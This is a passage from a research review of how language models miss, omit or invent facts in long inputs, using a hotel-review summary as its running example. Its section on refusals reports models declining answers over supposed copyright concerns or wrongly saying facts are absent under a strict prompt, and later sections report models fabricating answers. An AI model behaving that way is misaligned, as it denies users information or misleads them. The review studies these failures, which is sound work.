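Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the document test with recent models, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. They placed the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth document and measured the gap between the best and worst positions:

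| | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

Most models still had a U-shaped accuracy curve, but for GPT-5.2 in English the dip was only about ten questions in 500. These figures are for models that answered without extended reasoning. When two DeepSeek models reasoned first, their accuracy was more even across positions. The test was fairly easy, however, because it used only 20 documents, and the 19 without the answer were chosen at random and had little to do with the question.

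Models can do worse in harder settings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of other text and asked nine models to solve it. They moved the task rather than a piece of evidence, but the result bears on both. When the surrounding text was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated articles, it did 2 points better in the middle than at the end. Its accuracy fell in the middle only when the surrounding text resembled the target, and nearly all of its wrong answers there matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

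When the surrounding problems had solutions, three of the four newer models had accuracy in the middle of the context within 6 points of their accuracy at the end. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. Part of that loss may come from confusion about which problem to solve, and its exact size is uncertain because each condition had only 50 problems.

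Position can also affect what a model chooses to mention in a summary. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models selected promising steels to test next from a long list of candidates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list but still favoured certain positions. The position bias was much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches. A model that behaved similarly with 1,000 guest reviews would in effect ignore most of the reviews, but choosing steels and summarising opinions are different enough that this result is only a warning.

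Position alone is now a weak explanation when a leading model misses a fact it was asked about directly. It remains a plausible explanation for small models, open-ended selection and inputs full of similar text. Some models favour the beginning of the input and others the end, according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), so no single position in the file is safe for a bedbug report.

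### A small share of misleading text does most of the damage

Both NoLiMa and *Context Rot* found that distractors lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues measured how the harm grows with the number of distractors while input length stays the same. Each input contained one passage with the answer, and the rest was distractors and filler. The distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search program had matched to the question but that did not contain the answer. The filler repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." The passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so the longest inputs, at 128,000 tokens, held roughly 1,000 of them. Both the number and the length are close to those of the hotel reviews.

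The researchers raised the distractors' share from zero to 100% and asked 200 questions in each setting. On a set of real search queries called Natural Questions, with 128,000 tokens, the accuracies were:

| Share of distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% |

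The first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss for Llama, 63% for Qwen2.5 and 50% for Qwen3-Next. If every distractor did equal harm, the first 10% would have caused only 10% of the loss. Repetitive filler might exaggerate this effect because it is easy to ignore, but the pattern held for Llama and Qwen3-Next when random Wikipedia passages replaced the filler. The largest of the three models lost the least.

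Softmax offers an explanation. If p is the share of distractors, the weight on the right passage is:

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the pull that the competing text would exert if it were all filler, b is the pull if it were all distractors, and c is the pull of the instructions and the question. This extends the earlier formula to more than one kind of competitor. The researchers measured the margins on Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads and found that the right passage outscored the filler by 7 to 10 points, but the distractors by only 2 to 3. The two margins differ by 5.83 on average, so a distractor token gets about 340 times as much weight as a filler token. When distractors make up a tenth of the competing text, they account for about 97% of the competition, so adding more has less effect.

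Accuracy fell much less steeply than these weights would suggest, so the formula explains the shape of the decline better than its size. This fits the earlier point that one head's weight is not the chance of a right answer.

The researchers lowered the temperature from the usual 1 to 0.9, which in theory should have restored the right passage's advantage. Accuracy got worse, probably because the model had learned to work at the usual setting. They also shortened inputs of 131,000 tokens by removing either distractors or random passages. Until about 47,000 tokens remained, removing distractors helped barely more than removing random passages, so most of the benefit came from the shorter input. Removing distractors was clearly better only once almost none were left.

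Gao and colleagues chose their distractors with a simple search program that matches words. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, compared several kinds of search. Their test, HaystackCraft, uses 500 questions and the whole of English Wikipedia, nearly seven million articles. Each input contains every article needed for the answer, and the highest-ranked other articles fill the remaining space. Many questions require facts from several articles. They scored the answers with F1, here a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

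| | No distractors | 128,000 tokens, search by words | 128,000 tokens, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.6 | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 |

All 12 models in this comparison did worse as the input grew. At the larger input sizes, distractors from embedding search, which matches by meaning, were harder for 11 of them than distractors from word search. Embedding search finds texts on the right subject that lack the right fact, so better search can make the rest of the input more confusing. However, when the researchers re-ranked the results using the links between articles, the search found more of the needed articles and most models scored higher, Llama 3.1 70B by as much as 44%.

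The order of the articles affected some models' scores. With keyword search and a 128,000-token context, Gemma 3 27B scored 51.7 when the articles followed the search ranking and 38.9 when they were in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score barely changed, from 66.1 in ranked order to 65.6 in random order.

The researchers also let models refine the question and search again, but extra rounds generally made the answers worse, even for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give the nickname of the state that John Kerry's running mate had represented as a senator. It identified North Carolina and reported two slogans from the state's licence plates, but it missed the text about the "Old North State" and answered that the articles gave no official nickname. Newer models may do better, but the error shows how a model can find only some of the relevant text and still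 appear to have read carefully.

### A bedbug report among 970 satisfied guests

A bedbug report shares its topic, style and most of its vocabulary with the other 970 reviews, so its margin over them is likely to be small.

A rough calculation shows how much the margin in attention scores could matter. The sentences about bedbugs make up about 600 of the 133,000 tokens. If they outscored everything else by 8.5 points, the middle of the range that Gao and colleagues measured against filler, they would receive 96% of an attention head's weight. At 2.5 points, the middle of the range for distractors, they would receive 5%. With no margin, they would receive 0.45%, which is their share of the text. These margins come from a small model answering specific questions, so the percentages are only illustrative.

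The request also affects the margin. A request for a summary doesn't mention bedbugs, so the margin may depend on what the model learned in training about which details matter. If it learned that insects in a hotel bed matter a great deal, the reports would stand out despite the familiar text around them.

None of these experiments varied the tone of the needle or the haystack, so it is still a hypothesis that complaints are harder to find among praise. Gao and colleagues tested only question answering and leave summarisation to future work. Negative wording could instead make a review easier to find, because it differs from the cheerful text around it. *Context Rot* found mixed results on how blending in affects retrieval, which don't settle the question.

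These mechanisms apply equally to good and bad news. At the second hotel, where 970 guests report bedbugs, the 30 favourable reviews would be just as hard to find. A business with a bad record, or anyone else who would gain from a complaint going unnoticed, may have an incentive to surround it with large amounts of similar but favourable text.

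## Telling a failure to find from a failure to report

Retrieval failures and generation failures can produce the same summary, but they probably need different remedies. Shorter inputs or better search could help a model that misses the reports, while a model that finds them and leaves them out may only need clearer instructions. Researchers have designed several tests to separate the two failures, all of which rely on indirect evidence of what the model found.

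### Two ways for a complaint to reach the summary

Let "found" mean that the model picks up a complaint in its input, and "report" that the complaint appears in its output. Then:

P(report) = P(found) · P(report | found) + P(not found) · P(report | not found)

The vertical bar means "given". The part before the plus sign covers complaints that the model finds and reports. Retrieval failures lower P(found), and generation failures lower P(report | found). The part after the plus sign covers lucky guesses. Plenty of hotels have thin walls, so a summary that mentions noise can be right even if the model found none of the noise complaints. The model is very unlikely to guess that there is a wasps' nest on the balcony of room 214, so P(report | not found) is close to zero for a complaint that specific.

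Suppose a researcher takes 100 sets of favourable hotel reviews and plants one complaint in each set, a different one every time. She gives each set to a model three times, in separate conversations, with three different requests. The numbers here are invented:

| Request | Planted complaints recovered, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A direct question, such as "Does any review mention bedbugs?" | 96 |
| "List every complaint in these reviews." | 88 |
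| "Summarise these reviews." | 41 |

The four complaints that the direct question missed are the most likely retrieval failures. The direct question gives the model a word to match, which the request for a list doesn't. The gap between 96 and 88 therefore suggests that the model could find another eight complaints once it knew the subject, but that without this clue it did not recognise them as complaints or did not list them.

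The gap between 88 and 41 is much larger. The reviews are the same, and the model can find these complaints when the user wants complaints. Most of the 47 extra omissions therefore look like generation failures, in which the model treated a single complaint as out of place in a short overview.

The model may not have found all 96 complaints while writing the summaries, because what a model finds depends on what the user requests. If it did find all 96, it reported 43% of them (41 out of 96). If it found only 50, it reported 82%. If it found only 41, it reported every complaint it found, and all 59 omissions were retrieval failures. The results fit all three possibilities, and the researcher can't observe what the model found, only what it reported. Even the 96 and the 88 are counts of what the model reported, under requests that made reporting easier.

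The 96 may also be too high, since a model that answered "yes" to every direct question would score 100. To correct for this, the researcher can ask about complaints that no review contains. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to a share g of those questions, and guesses "yes" equally often when it has missed a real complaint. Then 0.96 = P(found) + (1 − P(found)) · g, which gives:

P(found) = (0.96 − g) / (1 − g)

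P(found) is 0.95 if g is 0.2 and 0.92 if g is 0.5. Asking for a detail, such as the room number, would make guessing much less useful.

The researcher should also check which complaints the model recovered for each request. If six complaints appear in the summaries but not in the lists, the lists understate what the model can find.

### The relevant passage alone, and no passage at all

Another approach is to test the model without the long input. If it answers correctly from the relevant passage alone but not from the full text, it has the skill to answer, and the surrounding text probably caused the failure. A run with no passage estimates P(report | not found), since it shows how often the model can answer from its training or by guessing.

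Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combined the scores from these runs into one measure:

share recovered = (full input − no passage) / (passage alone − no passage)

For example, suppose two models both score 0.60 on the full input and 0.90 on the passage alone, but without any passage one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The first model has recovered 63% of the benefit that the passage offers and the second only 25%, even though their accuracy on the full input is the same.

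Xia tested five open models. On synthetic tasks, the models recovered less of the benefit when the evidence was inside a long input. On questions that required several encyclopedia passages, they did better with the full input than with the parts a search program selected, so a shorter input doesn't help if the search drops something the model needs.

As Xia points out, the annotated passage may lack a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that helps, so the model can score higher with the full input than with the passage alone, which puts the share above 1. The share is meaningless if the model does as well with no passage as with the right one. A low share doesn't show whether the model missed the evidence or failed to use it.

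The design works even less well for summaries. A model that receives only the 30 bedbug reviews will write about bedbugs because it has little else to write about. Removing the other 970 reviews makes the bedbug reports easier to find, but it also removes the praise that competed with them for space in the summary. The new summary would therefore mention bedbugs whether the model had first failed to find the reports or had found them and left them out.

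*DocScope* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on questions about long documents, with more help at each step. The researchers supplied only the relevant pages, then added descriptions of the relevant regions on each page, and then added the facts those regions contained. Supplying the pages largely solved the problem of locating them, but the models' agreement with the facts kept improving at each later step. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck was extracting facts from the page. However, the last step gives a model most of what it needs for the answer, so some improvement there was almost inevitable.

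Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tried to count the two kinds of failure. They studied systems that answer questions about a user from a record of past conversations. For 300 questions, they checked whether a simple search program could reach the conversation that held the answer, and whether the system had answered correctly:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| The search program did not reach the conversation | 21 |
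| It reached the conversation, but the system's answer was wrong | 220 |
| It reached the conversation, and the system's answer was right | 59 |

Long and colleagues concluded that failures to use evidence outnumbered failures to retrieve it by about ten to one. They judged retrieval by whether a search program found the evidence, but some of the 13 systems in the study read the whole history directly. For those systems, a successful search shows only that the answer could be found. When the researchers supplied the relevant evidence directly, 80% to 84% of the wrong answers counted as failures to use evidence became right. Supplying it would have the same effect if the model had missed the passage, so these 220 answers probably include many retrieval failures. Long and colleagues treat the ratio as a rough indication that depends on the search program.

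### Reciting the evidence

A stricter check is to ask the model to copy out the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* used problems that models often solve when the input is short. The researchers put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with Paul Graham's essays between them. They asked for the solution in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure to recite.

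They used four tasks: adding up three variables from a list of 50, school maths, multiple-choice exam questions and short programs. The results for two of them, with and without 30,000 tokens of essays, were:

| | Solved, no essays | Solved, with essays | Recited, no essays | Recited, with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
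| Mistral-7B, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |

Llama's multiple-choice results are the clearest evidence that a model can have access to a text and fail to use it. With the essays included, the model recited just as many problems as without them, but its accuracy fell 24 points. Mistral's results are much less clear, because its recitation fell further than its accuracy.

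The weakness is that the models recited and solved under different prompts. An instruction to copy a passage directs the model to that passage, and a model that can copy 50 variables may still fail to find the right three when it has to add them. The evidence was also a single block at the very start of the input, where it was about as easy to find as possible. The recitation results cover only these two small models, partly because the commercial models sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

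To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, which contains nothing to distract the model, but accuracy still fell. They also masked the filler, blocking all attention to it but leaving the evidence and the question as far apart as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama still lost 50 points on the sums and 21 on multiple choice. The researchers concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

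Blank space mostly affected commercial models less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the sums at any length, and GPT-4o lost only one point on multiple choice at 30,000 tokens. A Claude model's score fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the same questions. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. The paper lists identical scores for Claude on two tasks, which is probably a copying error, so its Claude results may be unreliable.

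*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the conclusion about length. Liu placed statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler and asked small models for the code. At the full length, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when it could attend to the filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the filler was masked. Because the filler was neutral, the drop must come from the masking itself. Liu suggests that masking leaves long gaps between token positions, which models never encounter in training.

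Blank space may also hurt accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Liu's results make it doubtful that length alone caused the losses in the earlier experiments. They don't explain the gap between reciting and solving, which appeared when the filler was ordinary essays.

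When Liu filled the input with statements in the same form as the needle, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. The drop was partly due to the question being unfair, since a text that gives the river two codes doesn't show which is right. But reviews contain conflicts like this too, as when one guest reports bedbugs and another says there were none.

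Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received in each trial. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the five models did, while input length explained 2% to 8%. Attention to the evidence may be a better sign that a model has found it than anything in the model's answer. But Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so the link may not be causal.

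### Reading the model's internal values

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* found that classifiers reading a model's internal values could often locate an answer that the model failed to give. The researchers called this pattern "know but don't tell". They used two tasks. In one, the input was a list of 100 pairs of long random identifiers, and the model had to give the second member of a pair when the prompt supplied the first. In the other, the input was 30 documents, one of which answered a question.

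The researchers placed the target at 11 positions and collected the values that each layer computed for the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the target's position from those values. They used about 110,000 training prompts per task and tested the probes on pairs and documents that had not appeared in training.

For the identifiers, at least one layer always revealed the position almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. For the documents, the best probe was also right more often than the model. Targets in the middle of the input took more layers to locate, and the model answered correctly less often when the probe's best layer was later. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

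The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it had to choose among only 11 positions, where guessing would be right 9% of the time, while the model had to write out a long identifier or an answer to a question. The researchers also acknowledge that locating a document differs from being able to use its contents. A model may encode that the answer is in document 12 without having extracted the answer. A probe can also detect information that does not affect the model's output.

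The prompts in both tasks also specified what to find. A researcher could train a similar probe on open requests, to test whether a model internally represents the mention of bedbugs when the user asks only for a summary. If the probe detected it but the summary omitted it, that would be better evidence of a generation failure than the answer to a follow-up question, because the probe doesn't change the request.

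### When finding happens during writing

The decomposition into finding and reporting may not fit lists, because a model may retrieve items as it writes rather than find them all before deciding which to report. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) probed a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, as it listed three matching items from a longer set. Just before the model wrote the first item, its internal values revealed that item but gave little sign of the second or third. The model apparently retrieved the items one at a time, and each was harder to retrieve than the last.

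If summaries work the same way, a model that stops after 150 words may have failed to retrieve the remaining complaints rather than withheld them, and a longer summary might have included them. The length of the answer would then affect P(found) as well as P(report | found), making the two failures hard to separate even in principle. This is only a possibility, because the experiment involved one small model and very simple lists.

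Yu and colleagues also gave larger models 100 invented student résumés, about 6,000 tokens in total, and asked which students had graduated from a particular university. GPT-4o always answered correctly when there was one such student, and 65% of the time when there were five. When there were ten, it never gave the complete list. In 75% of those cases, every name it gave was right but some were missing.

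A list with nine of the ten students counted as wrong, but even under this strict scoring, a few scattered misses would have produced a better result. If GPT-4o had a 90% chance of finding each student, independently of the others, it would have found all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Different instructions made a large difference to the ten-student task:

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Complete lists |
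|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% |
| Think step by step, but do not check every résumé | 10% |
| Check every résumé in turn | 20% |
| Check every résumé in turn and keep a running list of matches | 90% |

So GPT-4o could recognise every match, but did not find them all when it answered directly. The researchers estimate that a model needs at least N + (n² + n)/2 steps to find n items among N if it checks every item and rewrites the list of matches each time it finds one. For 30 bedbug reports among 1,000 reviews, that is at least 1,465 steps.

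Checking items in turn has the same weakness as the direct question when used to measure what a model finds. It replaces one long task with many short ones, so it shows what the model could find by a different method. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and many newer models write out their reasoning by default, which may supply some of the missing steps.

### Scoring citations separately

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) came closer to the hotel problem by having models write summaries. For each topic, they used language models to generate about 100 documents, roughly 93,000 tokens in total, and planted specific points in them. One point was that a student meditates for 15 minutes each morning with a particular app. Each point appeared in at least five documents, so some were nearly as scarce as the bedbug reports.

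The model received a question about one subtopic, such as how the students manage stress, and had to answer in bullet points that cited the relevant documents. The researchers gave each summary two scores. For coverage, each planted point earned 100 if the summary included it fully, 50 if partly and zero if not at all. For citation, they compared the documents that the model cited for each point with those that actually contained it, using F1. They tested models on all the documents, and also on a selection of up to 15,000 tokens that favoured the documents with the most relevant points:

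| | Coverage, all documents | Coverage, relevant documents | Citation, all documents | Citation, relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 81.4 | 22.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Human annotators | not tested | 74.5 | not tested | 73.9 |

Claude 3 Opus fell 23.8 points short of full coverage with all the documents and 18.6 points short with the relevant selection. Most of its omissions therefore remained after the researchers had done most of the searching. GPT-4o's shortfall shrank by about a third. Some of the remaining omissions could still be retrieval failures, since a model can miss things in 15,000 tokens, and the size limit may have excluded some relevant documents.

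The citation scores help with the second half of the decomposition. If a summary includes a point and cites the right documents, the model almost certainly found it. If the citations are wrong, the model may have guessed, since a bullet about taking breaks while studying could earn partial credit without any support from the documents. But the planted points usually contained a number, date or name, which are hard to guess, so the low citation scores probably mean that the models often found a point and then lost track of its sources.

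However, the citation score covers only the points that a summary includes, so it gives no information about omissions. Laban and colleagues also told the models how many bullet points to write, which matched the number of planted points. A traveller's request for a summary contains no such hint, and the researchers expected the task to be harder without it.

### Refusals

A model may also find the answer and decline to give it. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) examined how models failed on long inputs. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer because of supposed copyright concerns, safety filters blocked many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, and DBRX often summarised the text instead of answering the question. An accuracy score would count all of these as wrong answers, the same as if the model had missed the passage.

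*Not All Needles Are Found*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether instructions can cause such refusals. The researchers cut Honoré de Balzac's novels to various lengths to serve as the haystack, and added invented facts about the characters so that the models could not answer from memory. Each quiz had 30 questions. Ten asked for a stated fact (extraction), ten required a conclusion from the facts (inference), and ten tested whether the model would recognise that the story did not contain the answer (faithfulness).

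They put the facts together in one paragraph and tried ten input lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's limit, and ten depths. Each model took every quiz under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an answer that the story stated or clearly implied. The strict prompt added that the model should answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and should not make anything up. The results at each model's full length, averaged over the ten depths, were:

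| Standard prompt → strict prompt | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash (1 million tokens) | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini (272,000) | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku (175,000) | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat (128,000) | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The strict prompt made ChatGPT-5-mini invent fewer answers, but it also made the model answer that facts were missing from the story when it could otherwise report them. The researchers call this loss a "safety tax". The other three models hardly changed, so such an instruction doesn't always have these effects.

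The drop from 89% to 72% is fairly good evidence of a generation failure. The facts were invented, so ChatGPT-5-mini was unlikely to guess them and must have found about 89% of them under the standard prompt. If it found as many under the strict prompt, it reported at most 81% of what it found (72/89).

The order of the prompt supports this reading. Both versions give the story first, then the questions, then the instructions. If the model uses causal masking, as most language models do, it processed the story and the questions identically in both cases. The strict wording could affect only how the model then retrieved facts and wrote its answers. Retrieval might still have changed, so a retrieval failure remains possible.

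Faithfulness scores need careful interpretation because a model that answers "not mentioned" to everything would score 100%. The researchers warn about this, and it seems to have happened in their second experiment, in which they scattered ten facts through an input of the maximum length according to nine statistical distributions. ChatGPT-5-mini scored 0% on extraction, 0% on inference and 100% on faithfulness in three of the nine quizzes with the strict prompt and in one with the standard prompt. It would have received the same scores if it had refused all 30 questions.

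The extraction scores for five of the distributions, with the standard prompt before the arrow and the strict prompt after it, were:

| Where the facts were | ChatGPT-5-mini | Claude-4.5-haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (uniform) | 100% → 70% | 30% → 10% |
| Mostly near the two ends (arcsine) | 100% → 70% | 40% → 50% |
| Mostly near the start (exponential) | 90% → 90% | 60% → 60% |
| Mostly near the middle (normal) | 60% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
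| Mostly near the middle, with a sharper peak (Lorentzian) | 0% → 0% | 50% → 40% |

The other two models scored between 70% and 100% on all nine. The researchers describe a "distributional collapse", in which performance falls because the facts are dispersed. But under the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 100% when the facts were spread evenly, 60% on one central cluster and zero on the more sharply peaked one. Claude-4.5-haiku recovered nothing from one central cluster and half the facts from the other. Clustering does not fully explain the failures either, because ChatGPT-5-mini still averaged 89% at full length in the first experiment, where all the facts were in a single paragraph.

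The researchers argue that the collapse is not noise. Under the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini got all ten answers right on the arcsine quiz and none of the ten on the Lorentzian quiz. They compared the two scores with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a split would be by chance, and got p = 0.00001. But the test assumes 20 independent answers, and these came from two responses. If the model refused the whole Lorentzian quiz, that one refusal settled all ten answers. The comparison also takes a highest and a lowest score from nine distributions, which makes a large difference more likely.

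If each quiz counts as one observation, one success and one failure give p = 1, which is no evidence of a difference. If four arcsine quizzes all succeeded and four Lorentzian quizzes all failed, p would be 0.03. Each quiz would need new facts or new placements, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time.

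## How models invent or distort content when the input is long

When a model misses a fact in its input, it usually still writes something in its place, which can be fluent but false. The model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and some continuation always looks plausible. If the right passage has little effect on those probabilities, the answer depends more on patterns from training, similar passages or the wording of the question.

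### Where the false statement comes from

Suppose a hotel charges for breakfast, but only one of its 1,000 reviews mentions the charge. From training alone, a model might treat "breakfast is included" as nine times as likely as "breakfast costs extra". If the model picks up the review clearly, the review might multiply the odds of "costs extra" by 100, making its probability 100/109, or 92%. If the review gets little attention and multiplies the odds by only 3, the probability is 3/12, or 25%, and the summary will probably state that breakfast is included. These numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't calculate the effects of its training and its input separately.

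Wu and colleagues saw this kind of guess when they switched off a model's retrieval heads and it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich in the text. The bridge is a good guess for San Francisco. Guesses from training tend to describe the typical case, so they are often right and hard to spot when wrong. Most hotels don't have bedbugs, so a model guessing about the cleanliness of one that does will probably not mention them.

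Medical notes provide a less artificial example. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an audit of three commercial products that write notes from consultations. In notes of telephone consultations, two of the products rewrote the patient's history as findings from a physical examination, which could not have been done by phone. Clinical notes usually have a section for examination findings, which probably contributed to the error.

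A model can also take content from the wrong passage when the input contains similar ones. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, answered a maths problem with the answer to a neighbouring problem. A model summarising reviews could similarly report a wasps' nest on the wrong guest's balcony.

Models can also introduce errors by copying details from the question. Liu and colleagues asked a model whether a hydrogen storage facility operating at 75 megapascals complied with the regulations in an input of about 25,000 tokens. The regulations set a limit of 70, but the model copied the number from the question and answered that the pressure must not exceed 75. A facility over the limit would therefore appear to comply.

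### Questions about things that do not exist

Some questions have a false premise, such as when a traveller asks what time the rooftop bar closes at a hotel that has no rooftop bar. The only good answer is that the reviews don't mention one. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test that includes many such questions.

Roig filled a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then used templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The documents share one pool of names, so the agent who closes a lease in one document can be the employee being evaluated in another. The database holds the right answer to every question, so a program can check a model's answers without help from a person or another model.

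About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the documents. Some concern a person or company whose name comes from an unused part of the pool, so it resembles the other names but appears nowhere. Others ask for a detail that a real document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The right reply is "Unknown" or "N/A", and any specific answer is a fabrication. These are the shares of such questions to which five of the models gave an invented answer:

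| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

Qwen3-Next-80B appears to fabricate far less when the input is longer, but the scores at 32,000 tokens are very rough. They come from only 11 unanswerable questions, each given to every model eight times. If a model always responds to a given question the same way, one question changes its score by 9 points. Roig suspects the 40.9% results from the small sample.

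A larger test supports this. It had four sets of 150 unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 19.9% of them. Roig gives the test's input length as 128,000 tokens in one place and 32,000 in another. The total token count averages about 27,500 per question, which fits the shorter length. Qwen3-Next-80B's true rates are therefore probably closer to 20%, 10% and 15%, which still don't rise steadily.

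GLM-4.6's fabrication rate was 9.7% on the larger test, close to its original 10.2%. Its rise to 78.6% on the longest input is too big to be noise, since the margin of error is about 11 points even if each of the 55 unanswerable questions counts as a single observation. However, between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on facts stated in a single document also fell from 91.4% to 47.3%, and some of its answers ran on until they reached the output limit. The fabrications may be one symptom of a general breakdown, although the model officially supports inputs of that length.

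The scores only partly support Roig's conclusion that most models fabricate more as the input grows. Of the 11 models tested at all three lengths, seven had a lower fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, where there were more questions, the rate rose for nine models, but only GLM-4.6's rose by more than 9 points. Length does not affect all models alike, and a user can't infer a model's fabrication rate on long inputs from its rate on short ones.

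A good retrieval score also doesn't show that a model rarely invents answers. In the larger test, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the questions about real facts correctly but invented answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% correctly and invented answers to only 2.1%. Roig takes this as evidence that finding facts and not inventing them are distinct abilities. They are still related, since the three models worst at finding real facts also invented the most answers, at rates between 38.8% and 54.5%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

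### Wrong details in regulations

RIKER's unanswerable questions can detect only outright invention. Liu and colleagues measured distortion with DetailBench, a set of compliance questions about 172 real and 150 synthetic regulatory documents. Experts recorded the correct details of each rule in the real documents, one for each of the five types of distortion, and a program did the same for the synthetic documents. The error rate is the share of these details that a model got wrong.

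For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the error rate was 22% with inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 29% with 16,000 to 32,000 and 36% with 32,000 to 64,000. The model's stated context window is 32,000 tokens, so the 36% rate partly reflects inputs that were too long for it, but the rise from 22% to 29% occurred within the window. Longer inputs also contained more documents (one to three in the shortest group, eight to 15 in the longest), which gave the model a larger number of similar rules to confuse. The results don't separate this effect from the effect of length.

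Qwen2.5-7B got 34% of units wrong, 30% of numerical limits, and about a quarter each of obligations, conditions and scope. Larger models did better overall, with error rates of 14% for Qwen2.5-72B, 16% for GPT-4o and 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even at these rates, a long answer is likely to contain errors. If a report contains 20 such details and each has an independent 16% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is about 3% (0.84²⁰).

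### Faithfulness by position in a summary

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models summarising a long input distort the middle more than the rest, which would mean that position affects faithfulness as well as retrieval.

To do this, they had to work out which document each summary sentence was about. They compared every sentence with every document using MiniCheck, a small model for checking whether a text supports a sentence, and kept each sentence's highest score. Averaging the scores would have been misleading. If a summary has five sentences and each accurately reports a different one of five documents, each document supports only one sentence, so the average would be 20% even though the summary is perfectly faithful.

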